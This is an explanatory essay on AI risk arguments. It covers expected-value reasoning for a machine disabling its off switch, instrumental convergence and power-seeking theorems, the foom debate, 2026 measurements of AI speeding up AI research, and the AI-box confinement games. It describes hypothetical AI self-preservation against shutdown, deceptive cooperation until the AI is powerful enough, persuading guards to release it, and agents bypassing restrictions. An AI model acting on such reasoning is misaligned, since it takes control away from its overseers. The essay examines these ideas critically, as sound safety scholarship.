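Suppose a machine gets 100 points if it finishes a task and none if someone switches it off first. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will. If the machine does nothing, it can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 points. If it gives up 5 points to disable the switch, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

The machine disables the switch because it loses 5 points by doing so, which is less than the expected loss of 20 points from being off. It doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake. Any one of the changes below is enough to reverse the result.

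| Change to the example | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 |
| The chance that someone switches it off is only 3% | 97 | 95 |
| Disabling the switch costs 25 points | 80 | 75 |
| If someone switches it off, a replacement has a 90% chance of finishing the task | 98 | 95 |
| It loses 30 points for resisting people | 80 | 65 |
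| People switch it off only when finishing would do harm, and finishing would then score −100 | 80 | 55 |

The replacement matters because the machine's goal is for the task to be finished, no matter who finishes it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a more extreme case, in which a machine destroys itself to make way for a more capable machine with the same goals.

The most obvious remedy is to penalize the machine for resisting people, but a penalty that works for small tasks can be too small for more valuable ones. If the task were worth 1,000 points and the penalty were still 30, leaving the switch alone would give the machine an expected 800 points, and disabling it would give 965.

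The last row resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which an order to stop counts as evidence of what the makers wanted. The machine accepts being switched off because it believes people would switch it off only for a good reason. If it came to believe that they often did so by mistake, it might disable the switch.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its most common name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that certain means would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed preserving oneself, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

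Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the subject but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He noted that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom also considered whether giving a machine a modest goal would limit what it does. Suppose a machine only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it could count again, and then build better instruments to check the count. A machine that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside and it has no better use for the resources. Because each check adds less than the one before, even a very small downside would eventually stop it.

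Bostrom's thesis has other exceptions. Without efficient technology, a machine might spend more effort acquiring new resources than they are worth, and one with powerful rivals might have to restrain itself. Greater intelligence is not always useful either. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Good behaviour can also be a means to a goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this helps it calculate more. Bostrom warned that it would turn on them as soon as it predicted that destroying them would yield more digits, so its past good behaviour would be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

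### From a tendency to a prediction

The argument applies to systems that have goals in the outside world and can work out what would stop them from achieving those goals, which excludes many systems. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems group at Utrecht University, objected that winning has no meaning for a chess program outside the moves it searches. Such a program compares board positions, and being unplugged is not a board position, so the program has no reason to prevent it. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro was describing a much more capable machine that could model itself and its surroundings. AI agents built on language models can reason about off switches, though it is unclear whether they maximise any fixed score.

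A machine with a suitable goal may still not do everything that would help it reach that goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguished three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third and strongest is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third supports the fear of an existential disaster.

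Thorstad observed that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals might show similar restraint. This is a good objection to any argument that infers what an agent will do directly from what would be useful to it. The objection has less force against a machine with one overriding goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

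Thorstad also doubted that developers would build a machine with such distorted values. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan, but a conversation is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do when pursuing a real task.

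In 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes bypassed restrictions to finish ordinary tasks. A system can therefore adopt troublesome means without anyone giving it a harmful goal, but these cases don't show that most goals would lead a system to do this, or that any system would try to take control from humanity.

### Mathematical results

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent scores each region separately and adds up the scores, but it can use resources from one region in another. Suppose it doesn't care what happens in the region where people live. If it can take resources from there without a lasting net loss, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as was used to build them, taking those resources never lowers its total score, and raises it whenever they are useful elsewhere.

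The AI researchers Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had replied to Omohundro that intelligent machines would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for many goals too. In the model, however, the agent trades only while trade brings it more than taking resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems follow almost directly from the assumptions that extra resources never hurt and that the agent always finds the best plan.

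Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what we can expect an agent to do when we don't know its goal. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined an agent's power in a state, roughly, as the reward it could get from then on by acting as well as possible, averaged over many possible reward functions.

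For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and receives that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one receives 2/3 on average, the expected value of the higher of two random numbers. The second agent has more power because it has more options.

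They then compared actions by taking any set of rewards and shuffling them among the states in every possible way. In one small environment, the agent can shut down, enter a room with one place where it can stay for good, or enter a room with two such places, so it has at least three permanent alternatives to shutdown. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice only when its reward is higher than those of all three, which happens in at most a quarter of the shuffles.

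Turner and colleagues originally proved that avoiding shutdown was optimal in at least half of the shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli raised the bound to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggested that in Pac-Man, where staying alive lets the player reach thousands of other lasting states, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

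These results concern optimal agents, which real systems rarely are. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the theory to policies that systems learn in practice. But as Turner and colleagues noted, developers choose rewards deliberately, while the theorems give every shuffle of the rewards equal weight. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

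Thorstad questioned how much we can learn from counting states. He imagined replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between different ways of counting sheep. But then we can't infer what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that inference.

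He also doubted that shuffled values were realistic. Given how they grew up, someone who wants to help an old woman across the street and would hate to rob her might not easily have ended up with those two values reversed, even though the reversal is possible in principle. Training might likewise make dangerous goals rare, even if far more dangerous goals than safe ones are possible. How rare depends on how well developers can teach a machine what they want, which was also what Yudkowsky and Hibbard mainly disagreed about.

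The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. As Thorstad summarises it, Gallow found that agents may tend to keep their options open, but argued that taking power from humanity might close some options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concluded that we cannot show that machines will seek power in a dangerous sense without assuming more about their nature and goals.

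*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is somewhat more favourable to Omohundro and Bostrom. It finds that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that knowing this is often not enough to predict what an agent will choose. Suppose a machine can have either a factory or a laboratory, and each would let it bring about outcomes that the other would not. We cannot say which gives it more power without knowing which outcomes it values.

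The prediction is stronger when one option offers nearly absolute power. A machine that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it liked best, so no alternative would serve its goals better, whatever they were. In the 2000s, the main reason to think a machine might get such a chance was that it might improve itself very quickly.

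## Sudden self-improvement

The faster a machine improved, the fewer chances people would have to correct it. If a system with slightly wrong goals became more capable over twenty years, its makers would see it misbehave while they could still switch it off, and they could give the next version better goals. Other companies and governments would have capable systems too, so no single machine could easily overpower everyone. But if the same system went from subhuman to vastly superhuman in a week, it could resist correction before anyone had seen a serious failure, so its makers would have to get its goals right the first time.

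A sudden leap would also explain how one machine could become powerful enough to turn the Earth into paperclips. People who expected gradual progress could still worry about misaligned AI, but they had to imagine a slower disaster, perhaps one in which many systems gained influence over years.

### Three meanings of "the singularity"

Much of the discussion used one word, "singularity", for three different ideas. Yudkowsky separated them in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*.

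Kurzweil described accelerating change, in which technology helps people build better technology, so progress follows a fairly smooth curve that forecasters can extend to date future advances. Vinge emphasized unpredictability, arguing that we cannot foresee what minds much more intelligent than ours would do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. Good proposed an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still.

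Of the three ideas, only the intelligence explosion gives a reason to expect one machine to leap far ahead of everything else. Kurzweil's idea doesn't require machines to improve themselves, since computers could get steadily faster for a century without any machine designing its successor. Vinge's doesn't either, because a superhuman machine could make the future unpredictable without ever improving itself. Their ideas also conflict, because nobody can extend Kurzweil's curve past the point where Vinge expects prediction to fail.

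### A simple growth model

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let I be a machine's intelligence, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = k × I^p

The constant k sets the initial pace. The power p determines how much faster the machine improves as it becomes more intelligent. In the table below, I starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so every machine begins improving at 10 per cent a year. The figures in brackets are the yearly growth rates at that moment.

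| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 5 | 1.56 (8%) | 1.65 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| 9 | 2.10 (6.9%) | 2.46 (10%) | 10 (100%) |
| 9.9 | 2.24 (6.7%) | 2.69 (10%) | 100 (1,000%) |
| 20 | 4 (5%) | 7.39 (10%) | None, because I becomes infinite at year 10 |

The percentage growth rate is k × I^(p−1). If p is below one, this rate falls as the machine improves, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is one, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above one, the rate rises and each doubling takes less time. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes 5 years, the next takes 2.5, the one after that 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

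No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, because it would first run short of energy, hardware or things left to improve. A runaway also does not have to be sudden. With p = 1.1 and the same starting pace, it would take a hundred years.

The model also represents intelligence as a quantity with a natural unit, but intelligence has no such unit. If a measure of a machine's ability grows exponentially, the logarithm of that measure grows linearly. The value of p therefore depends on the chosen scale, and people who argue about it need to agree on what they are measuring.

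### The debate of 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself this quickly. They called the sudden leap "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improved tools to itself and use them to make better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries.

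Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding. People have always used tools to improve other tools, but by his count, no more than three bursts of such mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where Engelbart had failed.

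Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved everything except the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve the thing doing the inventing. He called this recursion, and illustrated it with chip designers who run on the chips they design. Suppose they need 18 months to double the speed of a chip. Once they run on the faster chip, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. This resembles the growth model with p = 2. The calculation assumes that only the designers' thinking takes time, but factories and experiments take time too.

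Yudkowsky also expected a lot from insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. He used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show that steady work can have a sudden result. Physicists steadily added layers of uranium and graphite, but the pile could not sustain a reaction until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission.

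Yudkowsky's main evidence from nature was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but humans have travelled to the Moon. Evolution produced this difference in a few million years, without foresight and with no sign that each improvement was much harder to find than the last. He concluded that, at least in this range, more intelligence did not bring rapidly diminishing returns.

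Hanson credited culture with much of the human advantage over other animals. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no rockets, because they had not yet inherited the discoveries that rockets require. If the human advantage came mostly from sharing knowledge, it is poor evidence that a single machine could leap ahead alone. Yudkowsky could still reply that chimpanzees have no comparable culture because their brains cannot support one.

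### Growth modes and leaks

Hanson preferred to start from economic history. He divided it into three modes of growth, each with its own typical doubling time for the world economy:

| Mode | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

The change to farming made growth nearly 280 times faster, and the change to industry another 60 times faster. Another change of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson expected a far more dramatic change than most economists did. He thought it would probably begin with emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains, and would speed up a whole economy of competing firms, not just one machine.

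Whether one competitor wins everything depends largely on how easily the others can copy it. Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, including unequal resources, shared standards and leaks of information. He accepted that some early innovations had left a single winner, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily by then.

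Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and proposed others. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Another was whether a winner could shut others out. An AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could defend them against other AIs, whereas several companies can use the same good design. Hanson added many of these to his list but wrote that he was not sure he understood recursivity, the most important factor in Yudkowsky's case.

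Yudkowsky never gave a numerical estimate of how strongly an AI's improvements would feed back into further improvement, but he argued that a machine's progress in improving itself should either stall or accelerate sharply. Only a very particular rate of diminishing returns, he reasoned, would give steady growth at a pace people could follow. In the growth model, that means p very close to one. But the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for long periods even though its products help to make more products, so steady growth may require less of a coincidence than he supposed.

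Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on new concepts that nobody had tested on other cases, while Hanson's came from economics and had been useful many times. Yudkowsky replied that past cases are a poor guide to something without precedent. Both had a point, because concepts invented for one forecast can easily be made to fit it, but Hanson was extrapolating from only two changes of growth mode, in economies that contained nothing more intelligent than a person.

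By the end of their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, that past trends were suggestive but not strong evidence, and that some people should be working on Friendly AI. Hanson thought there was a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent. They debated again at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

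### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, examined the explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" meant a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument was:

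1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows for a much slower change than Yudkowsky expected.

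He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods can be extended, for example with more computing power or a better learning program. Others cannot, such as having a child, which produces a human-level mind but would not produce a superhuman one if done more carefully.

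The third premise describes the explosion. An AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, no generation will ever be 22 per cent more intelligent than the original.

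A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. For example, a war might destroy the laboratories, or resources might run out. Chalmers thought the most serious possibility was that people would choose not to build the machines or would actively prevent it. He separately considered whether much greater intelligence might be unreachable, whether each improvement might be smaller than the last, and whether a machine might improve only in abilities that do not matter much.

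Chalmers supported his assumption about proportionate gains by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing of importance. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad considered this far too little evidence for so strong a claim. Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, and later researchers have had to work harder for each advance. Thorstad cited economists' finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

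He also noted that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and weather prediction has improved roughly linearly. A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest necessary part, so an AI that wrote programs a thousand times faster than people might still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

These are good reasons to doubt that self-improvement must accelerate, but it still might. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew, and developers can copy an AI researcher far faster than anyone can train a human one. Harder problems reduce p, but not necessarily below one. To find out, researchers need to measure how much more progress AI produces when it helps build its successors.

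### AI research by AI in 2026

AI agents now do a substantial share of AI research under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

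Researchers are also using the agents much more. Emberson measured this growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by valuing their usage at list prices.

A success rate does not measure how much faster research goes. If agents did 46 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 54 per cent at their old pace, a project would finish only about 1.85 times as fast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI described humans as still central to AI development.

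METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR described as most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

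A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour, Cotra (2026) reasoned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes both from better algorithms and from training models with more computing power. If the growth of computing power has not sped up, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find over time. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

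Karthik Tadepalli thought this kind of reasoning gave AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. His model in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes about 3.5 times as much labour if experimental computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if it doubles too. On this basis, he calculated that AI's share of the acceleration was below half.

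The timing suggests another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. The company introduced reasoning models that year, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar factor in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same method later.

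Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a faster trend on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. It compared several curves, including a hyperbola, which rises without limit in finite time. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the others, fitted those three measures best. This looks more like one large improvement in method than a process that keeps speeding itself up, though it may be weak evidence about models whose development relied heavily on AI agents.

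### A break in the loss curve

The most abrupt change is in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* so that companies could begin to agree on shared safety measures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

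Yudkowsky's account would lead us to expect a sudden bend like this, but human work may explain much of it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of research took effect at once, and the company could use computing power it couldn't exploit before. On this view, the curve should become less steep once OpenAI has caught up.

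Loss also measures only part of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in reply and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one hypothesis from METR for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

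Yudkowsky was right that AI would do the work of improving AI, and Engelbart's failure was a poor guide to what happens when tools can do research themselves. Hanson had expected brain emulations to come first, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky did not foresee how AI would advance either. He has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

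Hanson more accurately predicted how the field would develop. No system has gone from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Progress has needed large staffs, enormous computing power and many separate improvements, and methods have spread between companies. OpenAI led after its acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic later caught up. Still, the acceleration so far is concentrated in a few companies, whereas Hanson expected growth to change across the whole economy.

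Neither record shows whether AI's improvement of itself will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked whether it would do so even if computing power stopped growing. He thought the evidence made this moderately more likely, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments might still prevent it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was more alarmed because METR had found no clear bottleneck, and he thought full self-improvement might be less than a year away.

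Self-improvement could start slowly and still run away. In the growth model, the machine with p = 2 has only doubled its intelligence by year 5, when the machine with p = 1 has reached 1.65 times its starting level. An estimate of Anthropic's speed-up that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 is far too imprecise to distinguish between these two cases.

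## Halt, confine, hurry or design

If a machine might improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct it, people have to decide what to do before they build it. In the early 2000s, people discussed four options: agree not to build superintelligence, build it but confine it, build it soon so that it could help with other dangers, or first work out how to give it good goals.

These courses differ in how many people have to cooperate. Yudkowsky stressed this difference in his 2008 chapter, separating strategies that one group can carry out alone from those that need a majority or everyone.

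| Course | Who has to cooperate | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Everyone able to build the machine | One group that carries on |
| Confine | Everyone guarding the machine | One guard who lets it out, or another project that doesn't confine its machine |
| Hurry | One capable team | A mistake that more time would have caught |
| Design | One capable team, if it finishes first | A flaw nobody noticed, or a faster rival |

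Yudkowsky thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but far easier than achieving worldwide political change. He had little hope for any plan that a single defector could ruin.

### Halting

Joy had urged people to give up the most dangerous technologies. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky objected that Joy, by writing "we", assumed humanity could make such decisions together. If it could, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. Even if most governments banned AI, he expected computing power to keep growing and make AI easier to build. A country that ignored the ban could build it first, then a small faction, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could stop the growth of computing should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

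He also thought a failed ban would be worse than none, because it would leave the work to people who cared less about safety. In April 2001 Eugene Leitl, a member of the same mailing list, asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied with invented figures. If an attempt to avoid every existential risk had a 1 per cent chance of working, and failure carried a 60 per cent chance of disaster, the overall risk would be 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 per cent. He argued that people should therefore prefer a course with a 20 per cent risk.

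The answer depends on the figures. If the attempt had a better than two in three chance of working, it would be the safer choice. Leitl had also asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. Yudkowsky said he would want an explanation of why slowing down reduces risk that was at least as detailed as his own of why it increases risk.

He opposed milder regulation too. He expected legislators to demand rules that a machine could never override, like Asimov's laws, and he doubted that any court could check whether a design was Friendly. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into independent parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

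Many of the early writers did not want to stop anyway. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not at least help to solve, and his examples included disease, poverty and ageing. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may think a permanent halt would mean dying of old age. Their case against a ban therefore deserves some caution, because those who knew most about the danger often also had the highest hopes for the technology.

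Their objection is still common. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a version from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, letting reckless developers build advanced AI first.

### Confinement

Confining an AI seems to need much less agreement than halting its development. An AI that can only exchange text messages with its makers can answer their questions but cannot build anything. Vinge had already argued that a much faster mind would find a way out, and Yudkowsky thought the AI would persuade someone to release it. People often told him that they could always say no, so in 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

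The other player was the gatekeeper, who had the power to let the AI out. The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky then wrote down a fuller set for future games:

- The players type to each other, and the gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason, or for none.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words doesn't count.
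- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- Neither player reveals anything afterwards except the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) reported three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could win. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose.

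The games do show that people can be wrong when they are sure no words could ever change their minds, since a mere human could do it in two hours. But nobody published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers took the game seriously or would have done the same with a dangerous machine. The players also chose to take part. The early ones came from Yudkowsky's own circle and were interested in the question, and he thought the later ones were mostly curious. Nobody can estimate from five such games how often trained guards would fail, and Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal.

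He suggested that later games could require a whole committee to agree before the AI was released. That would be a fairer test of how a careful laboratory might confine a machine, but he did not have time to run such a game.

Bostrom cited the games in 2003 as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined superintelligence might talk its way out. The web page he cited described only the first two, both of which Yudkowsky won. The games Yudkowsky lost make the evidence weaker than Bostrom's readers would have supposed, though a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

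Even a secure box would have left two problems. People would want to use the machine's advice and would need a way to tell whether that advice was safe. Other projects might not confine their machines at all.

### Hurrying

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued, much as he had in 2002, that someone would probably build it sooner or later, so people could not avoid its dangers. But if it came before nanotechnology and other threats, and turned out well, it could protect people from them.

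*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes a further reason from the 2002 paper. A superintelligence would speed up all of nanotechnology, leaving less time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence against them.

Suppose superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of causing an existential disaster, and nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance if it arrives first. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent, so on these figures it is better to hurry superintelligence.

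The argument is again weak in assuming that delay would not make superintelligence safer. If the extra years let researchers cut its risk from 30 per cent to 10, waiting gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, slightly better than hurrying. With these figures, waiting is better whenever it brings the risk from superintelligence below 12.5 per cent.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had given a reason to think that waiting would make superintelligence more dangerous. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can replace understanding, but it does not obviously make Friendliness easier to achieve. He joked that anyone who could build an AI on an ordinary computer of the time must be vastly smarter than he was, and hopefully knew far more about Friendliness too. With enough computing power, any good hacker might build one, or someone might do so by accident.

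This is a good argument against waiting idly, but a weaker one against waiting while people study the problem, because their understanding may improve faster than the computers do. The other reason for haste is also much weaker now. Nobody has built the self-replicating nanotechnology that Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected, so people have not needed a superintelligence to protect them from it.

### The race with careless projects

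Any team that takes time over safety risks losing to one that doesn't. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, and he thought better researchers or more money could easily make up the difference.

He also wanted the AI to pause so that its programmers could check it. In one version, it would count its improvements to itself and stop after 50,000 that nobody had examined. If it reached 51,000 anyway, it would save its state and shut down. He wanted such checks to be quick, so that a careless rival could not get ahead in the meantime.

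Yudkowsky did see one case in which careful developers would lose. With a huge surplus of computing power, developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it. Making it Friendly would then be most of the work, so any project that skipped this would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but not a hundred. For example, if each project had a 5 per cent chance of skipping safety, the chance that none would skip it would be 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred.

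He gave a different answer after he changed his mind in late 2002. He no longer thought he knew how to make an AI Friendly, so he could not promise that doing so would be quick. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve". If a team's AI kills everyone, it doesn't matter that the team was more careful than its rivals. He suspected that researchers worried about losing the race because they could easily imagine it, whereas killing six billion people by mistake did not seem real to them. He concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew it was safe.

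Whether this is the right choice depends on how likely a hurried design is to work. Suppose a team is certain to finish first if it rushes, but its AI then has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe. If it does the research properly, it has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first, and its AI would then have an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Its overall chance of success is 8 per cent rather than 1 per cent, so it should take its time even though it will probably lose the race. If a rushed AI had a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the team should rush. Yudkowsky's answer follows from his belief that safe designs are so rare that nobody will find one by luck.

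His answer is about what a team should not do, but it doesn't stop other teams. If a careful team waits and a careless one finishes, everyone still dies.

### Designing the goals

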